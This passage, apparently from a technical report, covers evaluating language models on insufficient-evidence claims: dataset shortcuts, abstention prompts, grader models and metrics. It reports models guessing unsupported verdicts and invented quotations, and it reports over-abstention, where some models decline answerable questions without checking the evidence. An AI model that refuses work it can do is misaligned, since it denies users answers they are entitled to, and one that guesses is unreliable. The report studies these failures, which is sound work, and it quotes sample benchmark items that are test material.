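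Human checking of individual items would not have caught this flaw, because it appeared only across the whole set. In a sample, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7 percent for SNLI. The three models date from 2023 and the researchers did not filter the output, so newer models and more varied prompts may do better.

### Hiding the claim

The reverse audit gives a model the evidence but not the claim. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, took claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. The evidence was the text of the top ten Google results for each claim, without results from the site that had checked it. The table gives BERT's macro-F1:

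| What BERT received | PolitiFact (six labels) | Snopes (five labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| Evidence only | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Claim and evidence | 0.292 | 0.313 |

BERT did best when it was not given the claim, though on Snopes the difference is tiny. A model cannot check a claim it does not see. Hansen and colleagues point out that such a model would give "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" the same verdict if both came with the same evidence.

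The search results must differ between true and false claims, possibly because other websites repeat the fact-checkers' verdict. Glockner and colleagues tested this on Snopes by separating claims whose evidence leaked the verdict from the rest. An evidence-only model did worse than a claim-only model on the claims without leaks, but on those with leaks it matched the claim-only model's accuracy, though not its macro-F1.

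Hansen and colleagues excluded claims that Snopes rated "unproven", so their result concerns true, false and mixed verdicts. The audit is at least as useful for insufficient items, because a marker such as "no evidence found" reveals the label regardless of the claim. The audit can also expose less obvious cues. In a FEVER experiment by Qiu and colleagues that used related evidence, a word-counting model had an F1 of 0.313 for the insufficient label without seeing the claims, and 0.373 with them.

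### Measuring length and overlap

A builder can also record the length of each item's evidence and the share of the claim's words that appear in it, then compare the averages by label and construction family. Training a simple classifier on these two numbers alone shows how well they predict the label. In the same FEVER experiment, such a classifier scored 0.406 on the related evidence, better than the model that counted words in both texts.

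The next table gives averages for several kinds of insufficient evidence that Qiu and colleagues paired with scientific claims. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Insufficient evidence | Length | Share of the claim's words found in it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed placeholder | 2 | 0.5% |
| Unrelated text | 182 | 9% |
| Hard items from search results or cited papers | 217 | 48% |
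| Hard items from the document that settles the claim | 24 | 23% |

The published averages imply that the evidence for supported and refuted claims in the main test was about 266 tokens long. A model can therefore identify the placeholders by length alone, and most of the unrelated text by its low overlap. Human checking does not remove such differences. A classifier using only surface features could tell the two groups of hard items apart with 99.7 percent accuracy, although people had confirmed that the evidence in both was insufficient.

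### Training on one kind of gap and testing on another

The most demanding audit checks whether a model that recognises one kind of insufficient evidence also recognises others. Qiu and colleagues included it in NEI-CAP, a procedure they published in May 2026 for testing insufficient-evidence labels. Their main source, SciFact, has 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, according to *Overview and Insights from the SciVer Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (2021). They used it to make five main families of insufficient-evidence items. The three easy families are placeholders, unrelated evidence, and "position-biased" items, which use sentences that come from predictable places in a document and do not settle the claim. The two hard families use high-overlap retrieval ("search near-miss") and unused sentences from a cited document ("cited paper"), both described earlier.

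Further families keep the claim or the source document fixed, or remove a necessary fact from HoVer's evidence.

The researchers trained DeBERTa, a small labelling model, on one family at a time and tested it on all five. Every test had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 insufficient items, and only the evidence for the insufficient items changed from test to test. The table gives F1 for the insufficient label.

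| Trained on | Tested on placeholder | Position-biased | Unrelated | Search near-miss | Cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Search near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited paper | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

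In all 15 training runs across DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT (a version of BERT for scientific text), models trained on placeholders recognised every placeholder but never answered "insufficient" to related evidence. Training on position-biased items did no better. Those items are about 22 tokens long, according to the published averages, so the rule "short means insufficient" would have worked for both families and failed on the longer ones.

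The scores in the bottom two rows are less impressive than they look. A program that always answered "insufficient" would have an F1 of 0.51 on any of these tests, about the same as the 0.508 that the model trained on cited papers scored on search near-misses. On the family it was trained on, that model's F1 scores for "supported" and "refuted" averaged only about 0.29. It seems to have learned, in part, to answer "insufficient" too often.

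Some of these candidates might have settled their claims after all, so Qiu and colleagues also used the 54 hard items that people had confirmed and that were reserved for testing. These are DeBERTa's answers to them:

| Trained on | Insufficient (correct) | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Position-biased | 0.0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Unrelated | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
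| Search near-miss | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Cited paper | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

Models trained on easy items mostly made the more harmful error of accepting the claim.

Training on a mixture of families helped if the mixture included hard ones. Recall on the 54 items was 17.8 percent after training on the three easy families, 77.0 percent after training on the two hard ones and 91.5 percent after training on all five. But training on all five covered every kind of gap in the test, so the 91.5 percent does not show that the model would recognise a new kind. Similarly, for reading comprehension, *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) cites work in which models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did poorly on questions from other sources.

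### A language model that loses the ability

Larger models that generate replies can often do this task without special training. Qiu and colleagues tested one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. Each fine-tuned version was trained on 831 examples, and the versions differed only in the evidence used for the insufficient examples. The last column covers the 114 claims that come with both deciding and insufficient evidence, and counts a claim only if the model labels it correctly in both cases.

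| Version of Qwen | F1 on placeholders | F1 on related evidence | Recall on the 54 hard items | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 53.5% |
| Placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 12.6% |
| Hard families | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 65.3% |
| All five families | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 65.4% |

Fine-tuning on placeholders cut the model's recall on hard items from 0.963 to 0.011, or about 3 correct answers in 270 over five runs. A developer who tested only on placeholders would have seen a perfect score and mistaken the change for an improvement.

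The test has only 54 hard items, so it can reveal large differences but cannot rank types of gap, and the annotators often disagreed about the type. Nearly all of these results come from scientific claims. The same collapse appeared on FEVER and HoVer, but nobody had checked those hard items by hand. The team fine-tuned only one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They excluded Llama-3.1-8B because changing the order of the labels in the prompt shifted its F1 by up to 0.22. Training on placeholders alone is also an extreme case, which Qiu and colleagues chose because it encourages the model to learn a shortcut.

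### Whether balancing can remove shortcuts

If audits keep finding cues, a builder might add or remove items until no cue predicts a label. This is hard because removing one cue can create another. Gururangan and colleagues note that if a builder deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in entailments and neutral items and becomes a cue for those labels.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that no amount of balancing can solve the problem. In its example of four invented reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears equally often with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

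Balancing pairs of words as well as single words can leave a model with nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with the function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the result alone, but the two together determine it. If every pair of inputs appears equally often with both results, no model can learn the function. The same holds for language if a builder balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the meaning.

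They also doubt that perfect balance would be desirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is pleased. A perfectly balanced dataset would prevent a model from learning these defaults.

The argument is strongest for training data. A test set isn't used for training, so its builder only has to ensure that neither the claim nor the evidence predicts the label alone, while the two together still determine it. FEVER-Symmetric achieves this for two labels. The point about combinations still applies, because word overlap depends on both claim and evidence and can still predict the label when each side is balanced. The point about defaults matters little here, since a test of insufficiency requires the model to set outside knowledge aside. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some shortcuts.

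### When abstention is the shortcut

Schwartz and Stanovsky prefer to let models abstain when the context is insufficient. A model that must choose a verdict loses nothing by following a weak cue. They gave RoBERTa a review saying that, to the writer's great surprise, the film had turned out differently than expected. The sentence doesn't show whether the writer liked the film, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99 percent confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". They suggest that allowing models to abstain could make them rely less on such cues.

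Qiu and colleagues' results show that letting a model answer "insufficient" is not enough to make it judge the evidence. Every model in their study could give that answer, but those trained on placeholders learned a cue for it instead.

A model can also pass by answering "insufficient" to nearly everything. SciBERT, trained on position-biased items, gave the correct answer on all 114 hard items taken from the same document as the deciding evidence, and it would have come first on a test made up only of insufficient items. When the same claims came with the deciding evidence, it was right only 0.6 percent of the time, so it was answering "insufficient" almost regardless of the evidence. Length is a likely reason, since the hard items averaged 24 tokens and the insufficient items in its training data about 22.

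Qwen also overused "insufficient", though less severely. Before fine-tuning, it gave that answer to 45 percent of the items in the main tests, but it was correct for only 34 percent. Training on all five families raised the share of claims with both versions correct from 53.5 to 65.4 percent but lowered recall on hard items from 0.963 to 0.856, so recall alone would make the improved model look worse.

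The proposal also includes abstaining whenever confidence is low, so none of this refutes the whole proposal. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa had high confidence that the evidence was sufficient but much lower confidence in its verdicts. It labelled 87 percent of the 54 hard items "supported" but gave that label an average probability of 54 percent across all of them, so its average confidence in those verdicts was at most 62 percent. A rule that withholds low-confidence verdicts might have caught many of them, but it might also have withheld many correct verdicts, and the published figures do not show which effect would be larger.

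### What to report

Qiu and colleagues end with a checklist for any test that has an insufficient label. A report should give:

1. the construction family of every insufficient item;
2. an audit of surface features of the evidence, by label and family;
3. which hard items people have checked, with a margin of error if there are few;
4. the score for each family, including the worst, next to the overall score;
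5. how often the model labels insufficient items "supported" and how often "refuted";
6. the model and how its developers trained it.

The list covers cues in the evidence but not in the claims, so a builder should add a claim-only baseline. A model that always answers "insufficient" gets a perfect result on the fifth point, so the report should also include the model's accuracy on the settled twins.

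## Putting the test to a language model: prompts, answer options and graders

A model's score depends on the wording of the test as well as on its items. Suppose a researcher gives a model the leaflet about the Mill Street library's story hour and café, and the claim that the library is open on Sundays. If the prompt allows only "true" and "false", the model has to guess. If the prompt adds "not enough information", the model can answer correctly, but it may also start using that label for claims that the leaflet confirms or contradicts. If the researcher asks an open question, the model may reply "The leaflet doesn't mention Sundays, but most libraries close then", and someone has to decide whether that counts as an abstention.

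Anyone who runs such a test has to choose:

- whether the prompt names an "insufficient" option;
- whether it bars outside knowledge;
- whether the model picks a label or replies in its own words;
- how much the model may reason before it answers;
- who classifies free-text replies, and by what rule.

A prompt can also state a penalty for wrong answers, which changes when a guess is worthwhile.

### Adding an "unknown" option

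Ling and colleagues measured how adding a third option affects models' answers. They took 500 problems from each of two logic datasets, FLD and FOLIO, using only problems whose premises prove the conclusion true or false. Three commercial models answered each problem twice, first with the options "true" and "false", then with "unknown" added ("uncertain" for FOLIO). Since every problem had a true or false answer, choosing the added option was always an error.

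| Model | Dataset | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with "unknown" added | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

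On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models abstained on 34.5 percent of the problems. They abstained more often on problems that needed more deduction steps. The position of "unknown" in the list of options made little difference.

The researchers then made each model choose "true" or "false" on the problems where it had abstained. The models were right 66.1 percent of the time, but some of those answers were lucky guesses. If a model can solve a share *α* of these problems and guesses the rest, getting half of them right, its accuracy is *α* + (1 − *α*)/2, which gives an *α* of about 0.32. So the models could solve roughly a third of the problems on which they abstained, or 11 percent of all the problems. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the researchers' follow-up prompt included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the answer could be reasoned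 out.

Ling and colleagues conclude that adding a third option causes these abstentions, whatever the option means. Their main evidence is that models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often when one of these words replaced "unknown". However, they also changed the instruction when they added the third option. They asked models whether the conclusion was true or false when there were two options, and whether it was "true, false, or undetermined" when there were three, even when the third was a random word. A model could therefore infer that "Cerulean" stood for "undetermined", and one reply described it as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

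Adding "unknown" as a fifth option to four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, perhaps because the researchers left the instruction unchanged.

They also argue that the models often reach the right answer in their reasoning and then override it. One of their examples is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Its premises establish that Jack is a human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". GPT-5.4-nano answered "uncertain" to the conclusion that Jack is an iPhone, reasoning that nothing forced Jack to be one. The recorded label is "false", which is correct only if "either … or" rules out being both. The model had shown that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but that is true both when premises contradict a conclusion and when they leave it open.

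The exact figures may not apply to the public versions of these models, because a partner company ran them on its own servers, where the researchers report that they performed very differently. The effect may also shrink in larger models. In the Gemma family, training to follow instructions made the small models abstain much more, but it made little difference at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

A model's own explanation for abstaining is a poor way to tell insufficient evidence from uncertainty in the model. Ling and colleagues asked models whether they had abstained because the problem was too hard or because the information was insufficient. The answer was insufficient information in at least 94.6 percent of cases, though the information was sufficient every time.

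### Over-abstention and the need for settled items

Abstaining on a claim that the evidence settles is over-abstention, the opposite error to guessing. The models in this study answered "unknown" to 85.1 percent of a separate set of problems whose conclusions were unknown, so their use of that answer was far from random. But the test would have missed their wrong abstentions if it had not included items that the evidence settles.

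Some newer models abstain far too often. In November 2026, *EarthRecord* (2026) gave models tools for examining satellite images and asked them about changes in land. Twelve questions had insufficient evidence, and each model tried them three times. Other questions required the model to recognise something in the images or calculate an answer from the data.

| Model | Abstained on insufficient evidence (36 runs) | Abstained on recognition questions | Abstained on calculation questions |
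|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra would rank first on the first column alone, one run ahead of Opus and Sol. But it also declined more than a third of the recognition questions (second column), mostly without viewing an image. It declined 25 of them on all three attempts, and Opus answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Opus and Sol show that a model can catch nearly every gap without over-abstaining.

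*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs to separate recognising that no answer fits from a general tendency to abstain. Eight models answered 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. One version of each question included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with another wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0 percent of the first version and about 74 percent of the second. The second figure alone would make the model look good at noticing that no answer fits, but it would have abstained on most of those questions even with the correct answer available.

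Across the eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points. The models had no source text to read, so the test measures their memory and caution rather than their judgement of evidence. Its design can still be used for evidence tests, because the informative figure is the difference in abstention between the two versions.

### AbstentionBench

The most widely used collection of questions that call for abstention comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They combined 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and BBQ, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six scenarios:

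| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | What is a television series' current audience score? |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament? |
| Underspecified context | What does the university hold every February? (The passage lists events in other months.) |

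Only the last scenario matches insufficient evidence as this report defines it. Recognising that Orwell didn't write *Tom Sawyer* shows that a model knows literature, not that it can spot a gap in a text. AbstentionBench's scores for underspecified context are therefore better evidence on insufficiency than its overall average.

For that scenario, the team also made new items from three collections of maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. One item is about how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, but it no longer gives the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. The prompt still lists four speeds as answers, with no option to decline, so a model has to break the format to answer well.

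The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. The main measure was recall on the unanswerable questions. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average, at 0.71. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion. Over-abstention was rare on most datasets, perhaps partly because the standard prompts did not invite the models to abstain.

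The team changed the prompt to a general instruction that, among many other things, told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. This raised recall, meaning the models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, with little loss of precision.

An explicit instruction about abstaining can change which model ranks first. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, ran AbstentionBench with and without one. The table gives F1 for abstention in two versions of Qwen3-14B.

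| Version | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that invites abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 54.2 | 70.2 |
| After training on maths | 60.8 | 64.7 |

The maths-trained version leads by 6.6 points with the ordinary prompt and trails by 5.5 with the explicit one. Reporting only one of these results would mislead readers about whether maths training helps. Li and colleagues treat the ordinary prompt as the main test, because a good score with the explicit prompt may only show that a model follows instructions. But the explicit prompt is arguably the better main test of whether a model can judge evidence, because it tells the model what the task is.

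### Reasoning on or off

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models their developers had made them from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| The same, trained to reason (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
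| The same, trained to reason (s1.1) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The paper describes this as an average drop of 24 percent, but the averages in the table show a drop of 24 percentage points, or about 35 percent of the original recall. The reasoning models did worse even on maths and science, the subjects their training had emphasised.

In the ladder problem, for example, s1.1 wrote several times in its reasoning that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried common textbook lengths, worked backwards from the four options, and finally chose 6√2 metres per second.

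Part of the drop may come from the test procedure. The team allowed about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then closed the reasoning and inserted the heading "Final Answer" before the model continued. That heading encourages a definite answer, and the team did not insert it for the ordinary models. An open-ended request for a reply after the reasoning would make the comparison fairer.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects on abstention. With a larger reasoning allowance, s1.1 became more accurate, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. For o1, abstention recall on science questions was 0.63 at the low reasoning setting, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models decline flawed instructions to a robot, found that models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less when they reasoned more.

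Ling and colleagues, by contrast, recommend extended reasoning to reduce over-abstention. The two positions are compatible. If reasoning makes a model more likely to give a definite answer, the model will do better on settled items and worse on unsettled ones.

### Scores of newer models

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran three later commercial models on one dataset from each of six groups. These are their recall scores:

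| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with missing information | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| BBQ, with ambiguous context | 100.0% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Questions nobody can answer | 100.0% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| False premises | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Facts that may have changed | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |
| Controversial questions | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100.0% |

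The first two rows come closest to testing whether models recognise insufficient evidence. All three models gave definite answers to about a third of the maths problems that lacked necessary information, though none abstained on a solvable one. They did much better on BBQ, where only two people could fit the description and the missing information is easier to notice.

These figures are rough. The percentages seem to come from small samples, perhaps about 50 unanswerable maths problems and 14 controversial questions, and Pan and colleagues report two different scores for their own model on the same datasets. All three commercial models have since had successors, so the table shows performance in early 2026 rather than the best that models can do.

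### Deciding what counts as an abstention

With fixed labels, a program can read the answer. Free text is closer to ordinary use and shows how a model fills in missing information, including any evidence it invents, which a label would not record. One BBQ item mentions only that a counsellor was advising Betty and James, and asks which of them wants to study science or engineering. The small model OLMo 7B chose Betty and supported this with a quotation about her plans that was not in the text.

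The difficulty is that someone has to classify each reply. Kirichenko and colleagues gave this job to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. To check it, they labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to develop the judge and tested it on the other half. Two larger judges had similar overall accuracy:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (chosen) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
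| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Pan and colleagues give the chosen judge's accuracy as 82.3 percent, without explaining the difference.

An accuracy of 88 percent is high enough to detect large differences between models, but it compresses them. The chosen judge misses 17 percent of real abstentions, and the published figures imply that it mistakes about 9 percent of other replies for abstentions. If a model truly abstains on a share *r* of the unanswerable questions, the expected measured share is

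*m* = 0.83*r* + 0.09(1 − *r*)

A model that abstains 90 percent of the time would score about 76 percent, and one that abstains 50 percent of the time would score about 46 percent, so a real gap of 40 points would shrink to 30.

This correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model and type of item. It evidently does not, because o1 scored 0.95 on one set of maths problems and the highest score possible under the formula is 0.83. The hand-labelled replies came from two non-reasoning models on the general datasets, so the 88 percent may not hold for reasoning models or for maths. Researchers should hand-label a sample from each model and type of item in their own test.

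The judge's instructions include the correct answer and a label stating whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that both may be unreliable. A judge that sees the label may interpret an unclear reply to match it, which would inflate the model's score. Hiding the label would avoid this and has no drawback. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) still used the same instructions in November 2026.

The instructions also count many hedged replies as abstentions, including a direct answer with a suitable disclaimer. This suits AbstentionBench's broad purpose, but a test of insufficiency needs finer categories. The invented replies below all concern the leaflet and Sunday opening:

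| Reply | Category |
|---|---|
| "Yes, it is open on Sundays." | Decisive verdict |
| "The leaflet doesn't give any Sunday hours." | Recognises insufficient evidence |
| "I'm not able to help with that." | Abstains for another reason |
| "The leaflet doesn't mention Sundays, but it is probably open." | Recognises the gap, then guesses |

Graders should report the last category separately. Such a reply is more useful than a bare "yes", because it warns the reader, but it still draws a conclusion that the leaflet doesn't support.

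The test's designer must also decide whether the grader reads the model's reasoning or only its final reply. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge both, it found more abstentions but was wrong more often, because a model may express doubt while reasoning and then properly resolve it. The score should be based on the final reply, since that is what the user is meant to rely on. The reasoning can help to explain an error, as it does for the ladder.

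### Rating the passage separately from the reply

Test builders usually know which items have insufficient evidence, but someone studying a working system that searches for its own documents does not, so they need a way to label each passage. Joren and colleagues used a language model as the rater. It receives the question and the passage, but not the correct answer or the reply under test, and labels whether the passage contains enough information for a definite answer.

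They checked several methods against 115 pairs of questions and passages that they had labelled themselves:

| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained to rate text | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| Model that checks whether the passage entails the answer | Yes | 82.6% |
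| Search for the correct answer in the passage | Yes | 80.9% |

The last method is fairly accurate, but it can fail when a passage contains the right name without connecting it to the question. FLAMe could process only short texts, so the researchers split each passage into pieces and counted the passage as sufficient if any piece was. This can miss an answer that depends on facts in two different pieces.

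The best rater may have a similar weakness with chains of facts. It judged 55.4 percent of the sampled MuSiQue questions to have insufficient context, although the sample came from the part of the dataset meant to be answerable. The researchers shortened long contexts, but allowing more text made almost no difference. Either many of the dataset's labels are wrong or the rater often fails to connect facts across paragraphs. The 115 test pairs included some questions with several steps but none from MuSiQue, so the rater's 93 percent score on those pairs doesn't show which explanation is right.

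With passages sorted this way, Joren and colleagues found that the large models of 2024, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were very good at answering when the passage was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models from that year, such as Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often gave wrong answers or abstained even when the passage was sufficient. The larger models were better at using evidence but not reliably better at noticing when it was missing.

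Memory alone does not explain all the correct answers that models gave from insufficient passages. Some remained after the researchers removed questions that the model could answer without a passage. An incomplete passage can help a model recall a fact or narrow down the possibilities. An answer reached this way is a guess if the prompt forbids outside knowledge, as the SQuAD 2.0 prompt in AbstentionBench does, but acceptable if it doesn't.

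### What happens inside a model

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues looked inside their ten small models for the source of unwarranted answers on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, a set of general questions with no definite answer. They measured each model's lean towards answering as a margin between the scores that it gives to possible first words:

Δ = (highest score of a word that begins an answer) − (highest score of a word that begins an abstention)

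A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

They then identified the parts of each model that most affected the margin, typically about 5 percent of those they examined. Parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering. The models contained information about whether a question was answerable, but it did not always determine the reply.

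Strengthening the parts that favour abstaining reduced unwarranted answers from about 30 to 20 percent, but raised wrong abstentions from 32 to about 42 percent. A separate small program that read the activity of all these parts cut wrong abstentions to 12.7 percent. Its decisions to answer or abstain were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin.

A prompt that invites abstention may likewise make a model more cautious without making it better at recognising when it should abstain. The main experiments covered only small models, and KUQ does not test how models use evidence.

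### Prompt conditions to run and report

No single prompt can separate a failure to judge the evidence from a response to the wording. The main prompt should define the labels and state the standard of proof, for example:

*Using only the text below, decide whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Choose "supported" or "refuted" if the text alone makes that verdict very probable. Otherwise choose "insufficient".*

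The other conditions each change one thing:

| Condition | Change | Items | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | None | Settled and unsettled | Guessing and over-abstention |
| Two labels | Remove "insufficient" and its definition | Settled only | Whether the model could solve the items on which it abstained |
| Knowledge allowed | Remove "using only the text below" and "alone" | Settled and unsettled | How far verdicts change when the model may use its memory |
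| Less or more reasoning | Use the lowest and highest settings | Settled and unsettled | Whether reasoning improves judgement or only makes the model bolder |
| Open question | Ask for a free-text reply, with no mention of insufficiency | Settled and unsettled | What an ordinary user would see |
| Open question with permission | Add that the model may say the text does not settle the matter | Settled and unsettled | How much the model depends on being told |

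The two-label condition should start a new conversation, without telling the model that it abstained before or that the item has an answer. A team that can run only two conditions should choose the main test and the open question, which together test whether the model can recognise insufficient evidence and whether it does so without being prompted.

For every condition, a report should give the exact prompt, the model version, the reasoning setting and the number of unusable replies. It should show abstention on settled and unsettled items side by side and, for free-text conditions, give the judge's accuracy on a hand-labelled sample from the same test. Each item needs several runs. When Ling and colleagues reran the problems on which models had wrongly abstained, the models abstained in all three new runs on only 66.1 percent of them.

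## Counting right and wrong answers: accuracy, recall and false support

The same answers can make a model look good or bad, depending on which score a researcher calculates. Suppose three models take a test with 40 supported, 40 refuted and 40 insufficient items. Model A nearly always gives a verdict, Model B is cautious, and Model C answers "insufficient" every time.

| Model | Correct label | Answers "supported" | Answers "refuted" | Answers "insufficient" |
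|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supported | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| A | Refuted | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| A | Insufficient | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| B | Supported | 28 | 0 | 12 |
| B | Refuted | 0 | 28 | 12 |
| B | Insufficient | 3 | 1 | 36 |
| C | Supported | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C | Refuted | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C | Insufficient | 0 | 0 | 40 |

These counts give the following scores:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
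| Accuracy | 68.3% | 76.7% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy on settled items | 95% | 70% | 0% |
| Recall for "insufficient" | 15% | 90% | 100% |
| Precision for "insufficient" | 100% | 60% | 33.3% |
| F1 for "insufficient" | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| False support rate | 70% | 7.5% | 0% |
| False refute rate | 15% | 2.5% | 0% |

For example, Model B's precision is 60 percent because 36 of its 60 "insufficient" answers are right, and its recall is 90 percent because it correctly labels 36 of the 40 insufficient items. The false refute rate is the share of insufficient items that a model labels "refuted", just as the false support rate is the share it labels "supported". These two rates and recall add up to 100 percent.

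### What each score hides

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Model A makes 38 mistakes, and 34 of them are guesses on insufficient items. Model B makes 28, and 24 of them are abstentions on items that the evidence settles. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does, and some scoring rules account for this by penalising wrong verdicts.

Precision can be high because a model hardly ever uses the label. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports a case like Model A's, in which a model named Jev answered medical multiple-choice questions, some of which had no answer. Jev chose "I don't know or cannot answer" 18 times and was right 17 times, but that was the correct reply to 162 questions, so its recall was 10.5 percent. GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6 percent of the answerable questions correctly, but its recall was 8.6 percent. Neither model was warned that some questions were unanswerable,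 which probably lowered both models' recall. In earlier work on the same questions, such warnings raised GPT-4o's recall from 3.7 to between 44 and 52 percent.

Recall has the opposite weakness, since a model loses nothing by answering "insufficient" too often. Model C scores 100 percent. *PeerQA* (2025), which tests models on questions about scientific papers, reports a less extreme example. In one setting, a small Llama 3 model identified 88 percent of the 112 unanswerable questions but also labelled three quarters of the 383 answerable ones unanswerable. Its F1 for the "unanswerable" label was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for a program that always gave that answer.

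Kirichenko and colleagues made recall the main score for AbstentionBench because the models they tested generally had high precision. That was reasonable for those models, but researchers need to check precision again for each new model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had perfect recall on unanswerable satellite questions but also abstained on many answerable ones.

F1 combines precision and recall, but the F1 for "insufficient" doesn't measure whether the model's other verdicts are right. If Model A swapped "supported" and "refuted" on every settled item, its F1 for "insufficient" would still be 0.26. Model C scores almost twice as high, though it never gives a correct verdict on a settled item.

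Li and colleagues found this problem when they trained one version of Qwen3-14B on about 23,000 unanswerable items and another to compare pieces of reasoning. The version trained on unanswerable items had the higher F1 for abstention. But when the prompt invited abstention, it answered only 68.1 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 84.0 percent for the other version.

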